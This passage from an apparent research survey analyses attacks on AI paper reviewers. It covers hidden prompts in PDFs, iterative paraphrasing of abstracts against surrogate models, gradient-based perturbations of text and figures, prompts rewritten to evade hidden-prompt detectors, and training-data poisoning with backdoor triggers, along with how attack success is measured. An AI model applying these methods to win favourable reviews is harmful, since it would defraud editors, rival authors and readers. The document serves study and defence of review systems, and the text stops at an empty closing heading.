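Suppose two PDFs contain the same hidden request to mention a certain phrase, but the organisers added one and an author added the other. The model receives the same words in both cases, and a scan for hidden text flags both PDFs. At ICML, the organisers' request is a means of enforcement, while the author's could get the paper rejected because the call for papers forbids prompt injection.

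There are good reasons to treat a venue's hidden marks differently from an author's. ICML's reviewers had accepted the rule that the marks enforced. ICML marked every paper, so it couldn't test only the reviewers it disliked, and it gained nothing from a particular paper's acceptance. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also assigns named officials to investigate suspected violations and lets them impose sanctions. An author has a stake in the verdict and no such authority over his reviewers. His harmless mark is still far less serious than a demand for praise, and a venue's rules could distinguish the two.

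Organisers aren't justified in hiding every kind of instruction either. If they hid a request for harsh reviews to lower the acceptance rate, they would corrupt the verdict just as an author does. A threat model therefore has to record both who added the text and what they told the model to do.

A reviewer who finds hidden text in a PDF can read it but can't tell from the file whether the author or the venue added it. Only the venue can compare the author's upload with the copy it sent out. If the venue announced that it adds hidden instructions, reviewers would be less likely to blame innocent authors, but a dishonest author's instruction could also pass for the venue's. To prevent that, the venue has to check each upload for hidden text before adding its own.

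## How the attacker's goals differ from a jailbreaker's

An author who attacks an AI reviewer controls only the paper he submits, and may borrow a jailbreaker's method by hiding an instruction in it. He wants a favourable review, which the model should produce for any good paper, whereas a jailbreaker wants content that the model should never produce.

| | Jailbreaker | Author-attacker |
|---|---|---|
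| Whom he deceives | Only the model | The editors, and any human reviewer who relies on the AI review |
| What he controls | His own messages, which he can rewrite at will | The submitted document, usually once |
| What output he wants | Content that the model's maker forbids | A higher score, a pass or the loss of a particular criticism |
| How he judges success | He reads the answer | He waits for a decision that other people may also have shaped |
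| Who else reads the input | Normally nobody, apart from the provider's monitoring | Human reviewers, editors and, later, the paper's readers |
| Whom he harms | The targets of whatever he does with the content | Authors whose papers lose a place, and readers who trust the result |

Some jailbreaks harm nobody because the user is only curious, but an author who manipulates a reviewer to win one of a conference's limited places takes it from somebody else. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), a study of style edits aimed at models that act as judges, warns that attackers could also lower the scores of competing work. An author who controls only his own document can't do that directly, and would need access to a rival's file or a role in reviewing it.

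### The two objectives

Let M(p) be a model's answer to a prompt p, and let H be the set of answers that its maker has trained it to withhold. The jailbreaker looks for

any p such that M(p) ∈ H.

A jailbreaker will accept any answer in H, the set of answers he can use. If he wants working malware, H contains only answers with code that runs, but each answer is still either in H or not.

The author starts with a paper x and chooses x′ from A(x), the set of versions he is able and willing to submit. With R(x) again standing for the reviews of x, he may have any of these objectives:

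- **A higher score:** maximise f(x′) over A(x).
- **A pass:** find an x′ in A(x) with f(x′) ≥ τ.
- **The loss of a criticism c:** find an x′ in A(x) such that c is in R(x) but not in R(x′).

Sahoo and colleagues assume that the author's first priority is for the paper to pass, and the second is a higher score to improve its ranking. These goals can conflict. An author who cuts a weak experiment may get a lower score for being less thorough, but he avoids criticism that would have led to rejection.

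### Why refusals and filters give little help

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and content filters scan its input or output for forbidden material. Both depend on recognising what is forbidden. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks for them, so a filter can block them without knowing much about the conversation.

Suppose instead that an AI reviewer calls a paper's experiments thorough and gives the paper an 8. That output is right only if the experiments are thorough. A filter that checks only the review gets the same text whether they are or not, so it has to block the review in both cases or in neither. To do better, it would have to read the paper and estimate V, which is the AI reviewer's job.

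In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) attacked AI reviewers through both text and figures. They point out that a manipulated review may be "perfectly safe, yet be fraudulently positive". They also ran a toxic-content moderation service on a set of papers, two thirds of which contained attacks. It flagged none of the papers, so its 33.3% accuracy came entirely from the clean ones.

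The service also missed all 17 of the real preprints with hidden prompts from Lin's list. GPT-4o, told specifically to look for attempts to manipulate a review, found 11 of the 17 and raised no false alarms. But on the constructed attacks, a model given that task flagged every paper, including the clean ones. So a detector has to look for manipulation rather than harmful content, and even then it may not be reliable.

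Checking whether a review looks normal may not help either. Keuper measured how similar in meaning the models' lists of strengths and weaknesses were to those of human reviewers. When he added praise to a paper, the models' lists seemed to move closer to the human ones, while the models' summaries of the papers hardly changed.

Refusals can still stop some attacks. Sahoo and colleagues hid a demand for full marks in a blank conference template. Mistral Small gave the template 35 out of 35, but Gemini 2.5 Flash declined, explaining that the demand conflicted with its instructions to review impartially and that the document contained no research. An attack that rewords the abstract or invents a result contains no demand for the model to refuse.

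### The case for treating them as one problem

The attackers' aims arguably matter less than the weakness they exploit. Developers want a model to put its maker's rules first, then the instructions of whoever runs the application, then the user's, and to treat a document only as material to work on. Both attacks break this order, a jailbreak by getting a user's message to override the maker's rules and a hidden instruction by getting text in a paper to override the reviewing prompt. A model that reliably followed the order would resist both.

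The experiments give this argument some support. Sahoo and colleagues rewrote jailbreak strategies to obtain high scores, and the strategies still worked on several open models. Zhao and colleagues found that models that followed instructions well were often easier to manipulate. The most resistant model in their test, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, produced a usable review only about 62% of the time, so its resistance was largely due to failing at the task.

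Sahoo and colleagues say their disguised texts worked partly because they got past safety filters. This is doubtful, because safety filters don't normally block requests for high marks. The texts also imitated the reviewer's required answer format, so a weak model may have copied the scores in them.

Jailbreaks and manipulated papers need different rules, even if they exploit the same weakness. A chatbot's user is entitled to give it instructions, and the hard part is deciding which ones to refuse, whereas an AI reviewer could safely ignore every instruction from a paper's author, who isn't entitled to give any. That rule wouldn't prevent jailbreaks, because a model could follow it perfectly and still answer a dangerous question from its user. It also wouldn't stop authors who reword a paper, leave out a failed experiment or invent a successful one, because they give the model no instructions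 to ignore.

### When a higher score counts as manipulation

Since no output is forbidden in itself, a test for manipulation has to compare the review with the merit of the paper. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, propose the most exact test so far. (This is a different Li from the one who hid commands in 898 conference papers.) It has three conditions:

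- The AI reviewer's score rises well above the original, so f(x′) ≫ f(x).
- The experts' judgement of merit stays within a tolerance ε, so |V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε.
- The text stays fluent, with a perplexity no higher than a limit λ.

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a language model. If the model gives each of the n tokens in a text the probability P(token | earlier tokens), then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log P(token | earlier tokens)).

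A perplexity of 20 means that the model's next-token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A jailbreaker doesn't need to limit perplexity. Computer-optimised attack strings often look like gibberish, which doesn't matter in a private chat but would stand out in a paper.

The condition on merit serves two purposes. Li and colleagues justify it from the author's side, arguing that human experts will probably keep reviewing papers alongside AI, so the author must avoid edits that lower their opinion. This requires only V(x′) ≥ V(x) − ε, since the author would welcome a higher opinion. The upper limit matters to everyone else, because a paper that experts now rate two points higher has presumably improved.

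Li and colleagues' test doesn't depend on intent or method. A cosmetic rewrite is manipulation if it raises f and leaves V unchanged, even if the author only wanted help with his English. Baumann and colleagues don't regard paper laundering, their single cosmetic rewrite, as an adversarial attack.

### Merit that nobody has measured

Li and colleagues tried to keep V constant by changing only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of the text. They had a model rewrite each abstract in three ways, each with a different risk of changing V.

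- **Restating** kept the original meaning and emphasis, so it comes closest to meeting the condition.
- **Rewriting from a summary** raised scores most often. But the instructions asked for more clarity and precision, so experts might also have preferred the result.
- **Overclaiming** exaggerated the contribution. An expert who noticed might have lowered his score.

The study includes no expert ratings of the two versions. Li and colleagues report that the rewritten abstracts had slightly higher perplexity than the originals, while restating and overclaiming made no obvious difference. They offer this as indirect evidence that better prose didn't cause the gains. But perplexity is a poor measure of clarity, because a precise statement of an unusual result is harder to predict than a string of clichés. They also found that marks for soundness and contribution rose more than marks for presentation.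 This is better evidence, because a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder.

In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Kaneko prefers strict paraphrase because, if a paper's content changes, a higher score may only reflect the new content rather than a flaw in the model's judgement.

Asking experts would help, but their ratings are noisy. To test their judge model, Yang and colleagues collected, from each of two ICLR years, 64 papers whose highest and lowest human ratings were at least five points apart. Li and colleagues intend ε to reflect this noise, but if that makes ε a full point, an edit could raise merit by that much and still count as leaving it unchanged.

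It would be safer to estimate how much more the AI reviewer's score rose than the experts' did:

[f(x′) − f(x)] − [V(x′) − V(x)].

Suppose human ratings of the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An experimenter would need about 70 reviews of each version to estimate the change in V for one paper to within half a point, with 95% confidence. Nobody will collect that many for a single paper, but one review of each version of 70 papers would give the average change with similar precision, if the edits affect all the papers in much the same way. That experiment could show whether a method of rewording usually manipulates AI reviewers, but not whether a particular author manipulated them.

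### What counts as a successful attack

Suppose an AI reviewer's scores for the same paper vary between runs, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the venue accepts papers that score at least 6. A paper with an average score of 5.5 passes when noise adds at least half a point, which happens 31% of the time. If the author rewords the paper and raises its average to 6.0, it passes 50% of the time. That is about 19 more acceptances for every 100 such papers.

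A larger score increase can improve a paper's chance of passing less than a smaller one does. If rewording raises a weak paper's average score from 3.5 to 4.5, its chance of passing rises only from 0.6% to 6.7%.

Researchers use several criteria for success, and whether the half-point gain counts would depend heavily on which one they used. Suppose an experimenter collects eight reviews of each version of a paper, as Li and colleagues did, and compares the two averages. The table shows how often he would record a success if rewording really raises the paper's score from 5.5 to 6.0, and how often he would record one if rewording leaves the score at 5.5.

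| Criterion | Real gain of half a point | No real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise in the average | 84% | 50% |
| A rise of at least one point | 16% | 2% |
| A statistically significant rise (5% level, one-sided) | 26% | 5% |
| The average moves from below 6 to 6 or more | 46% | 7% |

If any rise in score counts as success, an attack can succeed by chance. Li and colleagues report that the best of their three strategies raised the average score of more than 60% of papers. If none of the strategies had any effect and no averages tied, the best of three would still beat the original 75% of the time. Ties would lower that figure, but a success rate of just over 60% isn't enough by itself to show that the rewording worked.

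Li and colleagues also report a success rate of about 38% when they require a statistically significant rise. This is much better evidence, because three tests at the 5% level would produce a false success for at most 15% of papers. Their headline gains, 1.31 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 for GPT-5.4 Mini, are averages over only the papers that met this stricter criterion, so the average gain over all the papers would be smaller.

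Yang and colleagues took their success criterion, a one-point rise, from *Breaking the Reviewer*. They applied it to a single rating instead of the sum of eight scores, so the two studies' success rates are not comparable.

Raising a paper's score doesn't always make acceptance more likely. In experiments by Sahoo and colleagues, one strategy raised the average score GPT-5-mini gave by 1.84 points out of 35 but didn't change its acceptance rate. This is a failure for an author who only wants a pass, but it might help at a venue that ranks papers by score.

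Sahoo and colleagues try to combine these considerations in their Weighted Adversarial Vulnerability Score:

WAVS = 0.2 × score + 0.4 × flip + 0.4 × risk.

- **Score** is the gain in points divided by 35, or zero if the score fell.
- **Flip** is 0.9 for a move from reject to accept and 0.4 for a move into or out of the borderline category between them. A smaller move up within a category counts 0.1, and a leap from strong reject to strong accept counts 1.
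- **Risk** is the final score divided by 35, times a weight for the kind of document: 1 for a blank template, 0.6 for a paper that the conference rejected and 0.1 for one that it accepted.

If an attack raises a paper from 14 points (reject) to 22 (accept), the score part is 8/35, the flip part is 0.9 and the risk part is 0.6 × 22/35. The weighted total is about 0.56. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and a venue that uses scores only to rank papers would want different ones.

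An average can also mislead by hiding large changes in opposite directions. *Beyond Imitation* reports that its own review system had the smallest average change in score under hidden text, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.85 when the system gave the score itself and 2.46 when a separate model scored its reviews. If changes were normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, 31% of papers would gain at least a point and 31% would lose at least a point. The average would show no effect, but counting one-point gains as successes would give a success rate of 31%.

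### How a generous reviewer distorts the result

An attack can achieve little against a reviewer that already accepts nearly everything. In the invented example, a paper with an average score of 8 already passes 97.7% of the time, and the same half-point gain raises this only to 99.4%. Keuper's tests of praise ran into this problem with several models, as did Collu and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o.

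Scores also have a maximum, so measuring them instead of decisions doesn't remove the problem. *Turning Bias into Bugs* tested its style edits on a paper-reviewing benchmark with five models as judges.

| Judge | Original score | After the attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.28 | 7.44 | 2.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.67 | 7.63 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.01 | 6.50 | 0.49 |
| o3-mini | 7.43 | 7.67 | 0.24 |
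| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.90 | 8.38 | 0.48 |

The attack raised scores most with the two strictest judges and only slightly with the two most generous. But Qwen3's baseline was only slightly above DeepSeek-R1's and its scores hardly changed, so the baseline doesn't fully explain the differences. A small gain from a high baseline may mean that a model is robust or that its scores had little room to rise. A text like Keuper's, which condemns the paper, helps distinguish the two.

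An AI reviewer's generosity can also exaggerate the measured effect of an attack. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li and colleagues found that models systematically overrate weaker papers, which brings some of them closer to the threshold. Suppose human reviewers would give a paper an average of 3.5 and an AI reviewer gives it 5.5. With the same noise and threshold as before, a half-point gain from the attack adds 19 percentage points to the paper's chance of passing the AI reviewer, but would add less than two if the AI reviewer were as strict as the humans. Most of the damage then comes from the original overrating, but a researcher who counts decision flips would attribute all of it to the attack.

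WAVS has a similar fault because its risk part depends on the final score rather than on the change. Suppose a generous reviewer gives a blank template 30 points both with and without an attack. The attack has done nothing, but WAVS is still 0.34. It is only 0.32 when an attack raises a paper the conference had rejected from 19 points (borderline) to 21 (accept). Accepting a blank template is a serious failure, but it isn't evidence that the reviewer is easy to manipulate.

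### More praise or less criticism

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks raise scores mainly by removing criticism, rather than by adding praise. They counted the positive and negative comments in each review with and without an attack. With hidden instructions, GPT-4o's reviews gained an average of 0.13 positive comments and lost 1.37 negative ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's gained 1.13 and lost 2.62. The same pattern held for seven of the eight models. The exception was the small DeepSeek model, which often failed to write a usable review.

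Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite for visible rewording, which was more likely to increase praise than to soften criticism. This may be partly because the attacks differed. At least one of Zhao and colleagues' hidden instructions was to write a review without negative comments, whereas an author who only rewords his paper can't tell the reviewer to leave anything out.

That can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues also used optimised strings that contained no readable request, and these cut Qwen3 8B's negative comments by 1.33 while adding only 0.67 positive ones. With the small DeepSeek model, negative comments increased slightly instead.

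The studies also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues counted comments, while Yang and colleagues had a model rate how much the praise and criticism had changed. In the case Yang and colleagues describe in detail, the number of strengths rose from five to six and weaknesses fell from six to five, so by count, praise and criticism changed equally. But all five original strengths had become more enthusiastic, which a count would not show.

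Yang and colleagues' method may also have favoured praise, because their program kept only revisions that clearly increased it. Later rounds built on those revisions, but the judge still compared the results with the original paper, so these rounds started with the earlier gains in praise. It is therefore hard to know how much of the difference comes from the AI reviewers and how much from the selection.

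In the revisions that the program kept, criticism softened almost as much as praise grew. For Sonnet 4.5, the judge rated the average change at 2.75 points for criticism and 3.11 for praise. The bigger difference was in reliability, because attempts to soften criticism were more likely to backfire. To settle the question, a researcher would have to test hidden instructions and visible rewording on the same papers and models, and both count and rate the comments.

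The answer matters because venues use reviews differently. Where the AI review has no score, as at AAAI-26, extra praise may not help an author much if the review still names a serious weakness that a committee member can check. The review form also matters. *Beyond Imitation* attributes one system's small change in score partly to a separate limitations section, which the hidden text hadn't targeted. The criticisms in that section gave the model that scored the reviews more reliable evidence.

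## What access and knowledge the attacker needs

An author who wants a higher score or one fewer criticism from an AI reviewer has to find an edit that produces it. How hard that is depends on what they can edit, what they know about the reviewer, and how many versions they can test.

### Editing, knowing and querying

An author controls the source files for his PDF, so he can edit everything in it, including the visible text, the figures and the metadata (stored details, such as keywords, that don't appear on the page). Most experiments let him change less, and some let him change only the abstract. A real author will respect such limits only if he fears the penalty for crossing them, so an attack that succeeds under tight limits understates what he could do.

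The attacker usually has only partial knowledge of the reviewing system. He usually knows the scoring rubric, because venues publish their instructions to human reviewers and often give AI reviewers the same ones. He may have to guess the model and the rest of the reviewing prompt. He rarely knows how the venue extracts text, but this matters mainly if he hides text in the paper, since the model receives a visible abstract either way. An author who invents results needs none of this knowledge, and the fabricated papers in *BadScientist* did well without it.

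An author who manipulates an AI reviewer differs most clearly from a jailbreaker in how often he can query the target. A jailbreaker can retry on the real target until something works, but an author usually submits once and gets the score too late to change the paper. *ChatGPT* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an author who can't reach the model, its prompt or its interface, but can refine his text on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the real reviewer. Practising this way also attracts little attention, because someone who keeps asking for reviews of his own draft looks like any careful author, whereas a provider may notice a user who keeps asking for malware.

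Rebuttals are a partial exception. Many conferences let authors answer their reviews before the decision, so an author can submit a second input after seeing the first output. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 review 100 ICLR 2025 papers, then answered each review with a confident reply containing no new evidence. Scores rose by an average of 0.42 points with Gemini and 0.65 with GPT-5.1 on a ten-point scale, and none fell. The tactic requires a model that reads the reply and can revise its score, but people still handle most rebuttals.

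### White-box attacks on text and figures

Zhao and colleagues gave their attacker the most access. In one part of their June 2026 study, the attacker had white-box access to open models. They don't claim that a real author could get this with a commercial reviewer. They used the experiments to estimate how vulnerable a model could be at worst, and to test whether an attack built on a downloadable model also works on others. They ran these attacks on only 120 papers because each attack takes a lot of computing.

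For text, a program inserted a string and refined it over up to 500 steps. At each step, it used the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, to propose 64 variants and kept the best one. The attack succeeded, meaning it raised the overall score by at least one point, for 78% of papers on Qwen3 8B and 52% on a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

Ordinary hidden instructions, which need no access to the model, succeeded on 64% and 46%. They also raised the sum of Qwen3's eight scores by 4.2 points, compared with 3.3 for the strings found with white-box access. White-box access therefore brought no large advantage for text, perhaps because the program looked for strings that made the model begin a correctly formatted review, and the higher scores were a side effect. The strings also read as gibberish, so an author would have to hide them.

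For figures, the basic method repeats one small step:

i ← clip(i + α · sign(g)).

Here i is the image and g is the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would raise the score. The program moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the score, then clips any change larger than a fixed limit so that a reader won't notice it. Without any hidden text in the paper, this method and two related ones raised the sum of the eight scores by 9.2 to 14.1 points on three open models with about seven billion parameters, or between one and two points per score.

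Much of this gain carried over to other models. Zhao and colleagues' basic method added 12.2 points on the model it was built for, an average of 10.9 when they showed the altered figures to the other two small models, and 8.1 on three models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. A method that looks for the smallest possible change lost a larger share of its gain, falling from 9.6 points to 7.1 on the other small models and 5.5 on the larger ones.

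Resizing and compressing the images, as document software often does, removed about 27% of the gain. Zhao and colleagues measured this loss separately from the loss in transfer. If the two losses compound, the basic method would add about six points on a larger model, or roughly 0.7 per score. All the targets were open models, so the results don't show whether such images would work on ChatGPT or Claude.

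White-box access is realistic in one case, when a venue runs an open model on its own computers to keep submissions confidential and names the model. Any author can then download the same one.

### Hidden prompts improved on a surrogate

*Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an author who copies a hidden prompt with one who improves it by trial and error. The researchers took four prompts word for word from the preprints on Lin's list: a command to be positive, a request to recommend acceptance, a combination of the two, and the long outline of a review. They hid each at the end of 100 randomly chosen ICLR 2025 papers and collected three reviews of each version.

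In the second attack, a model read the previous prompt and the resulting review, then wrote a stronger prompt. It repeated this for up to three rounds, stopping early if the paper scored 10. Zhou and colleagues then tested the best prompt developed on each model on the other two models. They mainly measured the average rating out of 10 and set no threshold for success.

| AI reviewer | Original | Best copied prompt | Improved on the same model | Improved on Gemini | Improved on DeepSeek | Improved on GPT-5 |
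|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 10.00 | – | 8.82 | 9.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 | 9.84 | – | 9.78 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 7.96 | 6.77 | 5.88 | – |

Only one of the six transferred prompts beat the best copied one. An author who practised on the wrong model would usually have done no better than one who copied the best public prompt.

But he would have had to copy the right text. The combined prompt worked best on Gemini and DeepSeek but raised GPT-5's average score by only 0.20. The outline worked best on GPT-5 but was well behind on the other two. The prompts that had been refined by testing on GPT-5 and Gemini did well on every model, so for an author who doesn't know which model will review the paper, practice mainly reduces the risk of choosing a bad prompt. Collu and colleagues had similar trouble when they moved their hidden texts from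 GPT-4o to Gemini.

Some of the loss in transfer is probably due to chance. Zhou and colleagues kept the highest score from several rounds and picked the best prompt for the transfer test, so the scores for the same model are inflated by chance. In the main experiment, GPT-5's average after three rounds was 6.99, almost a point lower than in the table and hardly better than the 6.97 from the copied outline, which took no practice.

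None of Sahoo and colleagues' 15 strategies raised GPT-5's acceptance rate, but the outline, which was copied from a preprint, raised its average score here from below 6 to nearly 7.

The author doesn't seem to need to know where to put the text. Gemini's average was between 8.90 and 8.97 with the combined prompt at the top of the first page, in the middle of the paper or at the end. But Torrielli and colleagues found that earlier instructions had more influence, so the effect of position may depend on the model or the wording. The author does need to know whether the software reads the text stored in the PDF or images of the pages, because hidden text is lost in the images.

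### Paraphrasing the abstract

An author who rewords visible text avoids this problem but may need many more tests. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko allowed the attacker only to paraphrase the abstract. In each of 32 rounds, a model wrote eight paraphrases and the AI reviewer scored each one eight times. The model then used the paraphrases and their average scores as examples in the next round. The program discarded any paraphrase whose meaning differed too much from the original's, by an automatic measure, or whose perplexity was more than 1.2 times the original's.

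The test papers were preprints formatted for five conferences that hadn't accepted them. The AI reviewers had given all of them less than half the maximum score, so the scores had plenty of room to rise. Kaneko compared average scores and set no threshold for success. Under ICLR's instructions, the average rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the model that wrote the paraphrases and how much of the paper it saw. When the same number of paraphrases were drawn without learning from their scores, the average reached only 4.6, so most of the gain depended on feedback.

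Kaneko also tried PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one model keeps revising a prompt until another complies. Three doctoral students rated, on a scale from 0 to 2, how well the new abstracts kept the original meaning. PAIR's abstracts averaged 0.5 to 0.7, while those from the paraphrase search averaged 1.7 to 1.8. A change in meaning doesn't matter to a jailbreaker, but an author's abstract must still describe the paper, so an author can't use such a method as it stands.

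This attack raised scores about half as much when the attacker didn't know which model would judge the paper. The original papers scored 2.7 on average across the five conferences, whose maximum scores range from 5 to 10. The attack raised that average by 1.5 to 1.8 points when the model that guided the search also judged the result, and by 0.5 to 1.1 points when a different model judged it. Kaneko concludes that keeping the model secret reduces the threat but doesn't remove it.

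### Rewording for an unknown reviewer

Li and colleagues, who proposed the formal test of whether an edit leaves merit unchanged, ran a shorter search. In each of five rounds, a model wrote four versions of the abstract, the surrogate reviewed each version six times, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. The abstract was about 280 tokens long, roughly 3.5% of a typical paper.

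The main results come from 80 rejected conference submissions, half of them written by AI. With the best of three rewording strategies for each paper, about 38% of papers made statistically significant gains. An attacker would need to run three searches per paper to match that rate. The rate was above 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected and below 30% for borderline ones.

To imitate an author who doesn't know the reviewer, Li and colleagues changed the model or the reviewing prompt after the search ended. They tried a larger model from the same company, a model from another company, a prompt with almost no guidance, and a more elaborate prompt. Success rates generally fell, but the average gain among the successes stayed about the same.

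The second finding is less impressive than it sounds, because a paper counts as a success only if its score rises by a statistically significant amount, so the average gain among successes can't fall very far. If fewer papers succeed, the average gain over all papers probably falls too. Li and colleagues regard their transfer results as roughly a lower limit because an attacker could optimise against several models and prompts at once, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

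Evidence from journals is weaker. On 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*, the most effective single strategy succeeded on four (20%) with Gemini 3 Flash, about the same rate as on the conference papers. With GPT-5.4 Mini, it succeeded on only one (5%), as many as a test at the 5% level would produce by chance. The journal papers were also more than twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract made up only about 1.5% of their text.

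Rewording a paper without testing the changes can lower its score. Wang and colleagues had a program rewrite the key claims of their 100 papers in a bolder tone, with no feedback from the reviewer. Average scores fell slightly, by 0.10 points with Gemini and 0.24 with GPT-5.1. A cautious tone lowered scores more, by 0.52 and 0.26 points. An author who guesses that AI reviewers favor confidence may therefore gain nothing. Testing would let him discard the guesses that fail.

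### What the tests cost

The number of surrogate reviews per paper varies enormously between attacks:

| Attack | Reviews per paper |
|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, copied hidden prompt | 0 |
| Zhou and colleagues, improved hidden prompt | Up to 4 |
| Yang and colleagues, rewording throughout the paper | Up to 27 |
| Li and colleagues, rewording of the abstract | Usually 120 |
| Kaneko, paraphrase of the abstract | 2,048 |

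Li and colleagues say their usual search takes about five minutes and costs about $1, or less than a cent per review, for a ten-page conference paper. Kaneko's search needs 17 times as many reviews, so it would cost about $17 at the same price per review, and about $200 even at ten cents a review. An author whose career depends on a publication might be willing to pay that, although Yang and colleagues call the search "extremely costly".

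Authors who spend more may be able to raise their ratings further. Li and colleagues took one paper whose rating hadn't risen significantly under their usual five-round search and ran 50 rounds instead, at about 17 times the cost. The rating rose by about one point on top of the half point already gained. They worry that this favours authors with more money, but a single paper is weak evidence, and few research groups would be unable to afford such small sums.

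The kind of feedback may matter as much as the amount. The programs by Kaneko and by Li and colleagues learned only from scores. The two cheaper searches also used the reviewer's comments, from which an attacker can learn what to change. The attacks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the comments, but the comparison suggests that a venue reveals more by returning a full review than just a score.

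### Attackers who alter the reviewer's data

Some threat models include an attacker who corrupts the material an AI reviewer learns from. Wang and colleagues describe two methods. In data contamination, the attacker fills public archives with poor papers so that a model trained on them learns lower standards. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants documents that teach the model to respond favourably to a trigger, such as a faint pattern in figures, then puts the trigger in later submissions. Wang and colleagues know of no confirmed attack of either kind on collections of academic papers.

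An attacker who poisons the training data changes the reviewer f itself, whereas an author who manipulates a submission only changes x to x′. The poisoner has to act long before the review and depends on a developer to collect the poisoned documents and train on them. The attack can also affect papers the poisoner has never seen, including those of rivals. Checking submissions can't undo that damage, because the fault is in the model.

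An attacker who targets retrieval needs only a little more access than an ordinary author has. Some AI reviewers look up related work, and the one at AAAI-26 could search the web. An author could publish a web page that praises his line of research and hope that the reviewer finds it. He would then control both the paper and the web page, but he still wouldn't need access to the model.

To estimate the effect, Wang and colleagues gave their AI reviewers summaries that portrayed a paper's field as either flourishing or stagnant. The flattering summaries raised the average score Gemini gave by 0.16 points but had no clear effect on GPT-5.1's scores. The unflattering ones lowered GPT-5.1's average by 0.31 points but had no clear effect on Gemini's. These shifts are small, and the experiment supplied the summaries directly, whereas a real attacker would also have to get the reviewer to retrieve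 their page.

### Which assumptions are realistic

The three uses of AI reviewers give an author different opportunities:

| Assumption | Private use | Official review | Automated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knows the model | He can guess among a few popular chatbots | Only if the venue names it | Only if the venue names it |
| He knows the reviewing prompt | No | Only if the venue publishes it | Only if the venue publishes it |
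| He can practise on the same model | Yes, if he guesses correctly | Yes, if it is publicly available | Yes, if it is publicly available |
| The real reviewer gives him feedback in time | No | Perhaps at the rebuttal | Yes, if he can resubmit freely |

When a reviewer uses a chatbot privately, the most realistic attacker practises on one or more popular chatbots and submits the paper once. The transfer experiments of Zhou and colleagues, Kaneko, and Li and colleagues are closest to this situation. In other experiments, such as Yang and colleagues' main one, the attacker tests every version on the real reviewer. Those results show what the realistic attacker could achieve if he guessed both the model and the prompt correctly.

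An official AI reviewer is easier to prepare for, because the same system reads every paper and may be used again the next year. Some venues also give authors AI feedback before the deadline. Li and colleagues note that ICML 2026 gave authors access to Google's Paper Assistant Tool for this purpose. Such a tool is useful to honest authors, but dishonest authors can also use it as a convenient surrogate for the official reviewer. If a venue used the same system for its official reviews, authors could test their manipulations on the actual reviewer before submitting.

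Authors could come closest to a jailbreaker's position with a service that scores papers immediately and accepts unlimited resubmissions, because they could test attacks on the target itself. The Open Conference of AI Agents for Science gave authors only one attempt at its automated filter. Three models reviewed each paper under the NeurIPS guidelines, which are public, and human experts then examined papers that scored above 4, so passing the filter didn't guarantee acceptance.

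Code review already allows repeated attempts, since a contributor can revise a blocked change and resubmit it. Tests that give an attacker one attempt and no feedback may therefore underestimate what he can do.

### Whether to publish the model and prompt

If a venue publishes its model and reviewing prompt, authors can build a better surrogate. Kaneko's averages give a rough idea of how much this helps. When the attacker knew the model, he gained about 1.6 points, and when he practised on the wrong one he gained about 0.8. Suppose he knows that the venue uses one of three models, with equal probability, and picks one to practise on. His expected gain is

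(1/3 × 1.6) + (2/3 × 0.8) ≈ 1.1 points.

Keeping the choice secret would reduce the attacker's gain by about a third. Keeping the prompt secret may reduce it less. Collu and colleagues' hidden text worked almost equally well under four different reviewing prompts, but changing the prompt generally made Li and colleagues' reworded abstracts less successful.

Secrecy about how a venue's AI reviewer works hinders auditors more than attackers. An attacker can work with a rough copy of the reviewer, because even part of the possible gain may get the paper accepted. An auditor measuring how easily the reviewer can be manipulated needs the same model, prompt and text extraction that the venue uses. GPT-5-mini looked defenceless in Keuper's experiment but robust in one by Sahoo and colleagues, so a test on a similar system may be badly misleading.

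A venue could give selected auditors private access, but authors would have to trust the venue's choice of auditor. Secrets can also leak, and a leak helps only the authors who hear of it. Publishing the prompt and rubric seems likely to help auditors more than attackers. The case for naming the model in advance is weaker. A venue could choose at random among several models and name them after the decisions. This would keep most of the protection of secrecy and still let outsiders repeat the reviews.

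Knowing about a detector of hidden prompts can help an attacker a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues told DeepSeek to look for hidden prompts before scoring, it detected 99 of 100 attacks, and the average rating fell from 10.00 to 7.27. They then told a model to write new prompts that would avoid detection. DeepSeek caught only 24 of 100, and the average was 8.11. The attacker gave up some of the gain to stay hidden but still scored about a point above the original papers' average. A venue can announce that it checks for hidden prompts without publishing how, much as ICML made its method public but kept its chosen phrases secret.

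## Whether better models, human decisions and penalties contain the threat

A venue that can't catch every manipulated paper may still expect little harm, because newer models may ignore the manipulation, people usually make the final decision, and an author who cheats risks his reputation. These safeguards limit an author who hides instructions in his paper much more than one who rewords the paper or conceals a flaw.

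### Tests on models released in 2026

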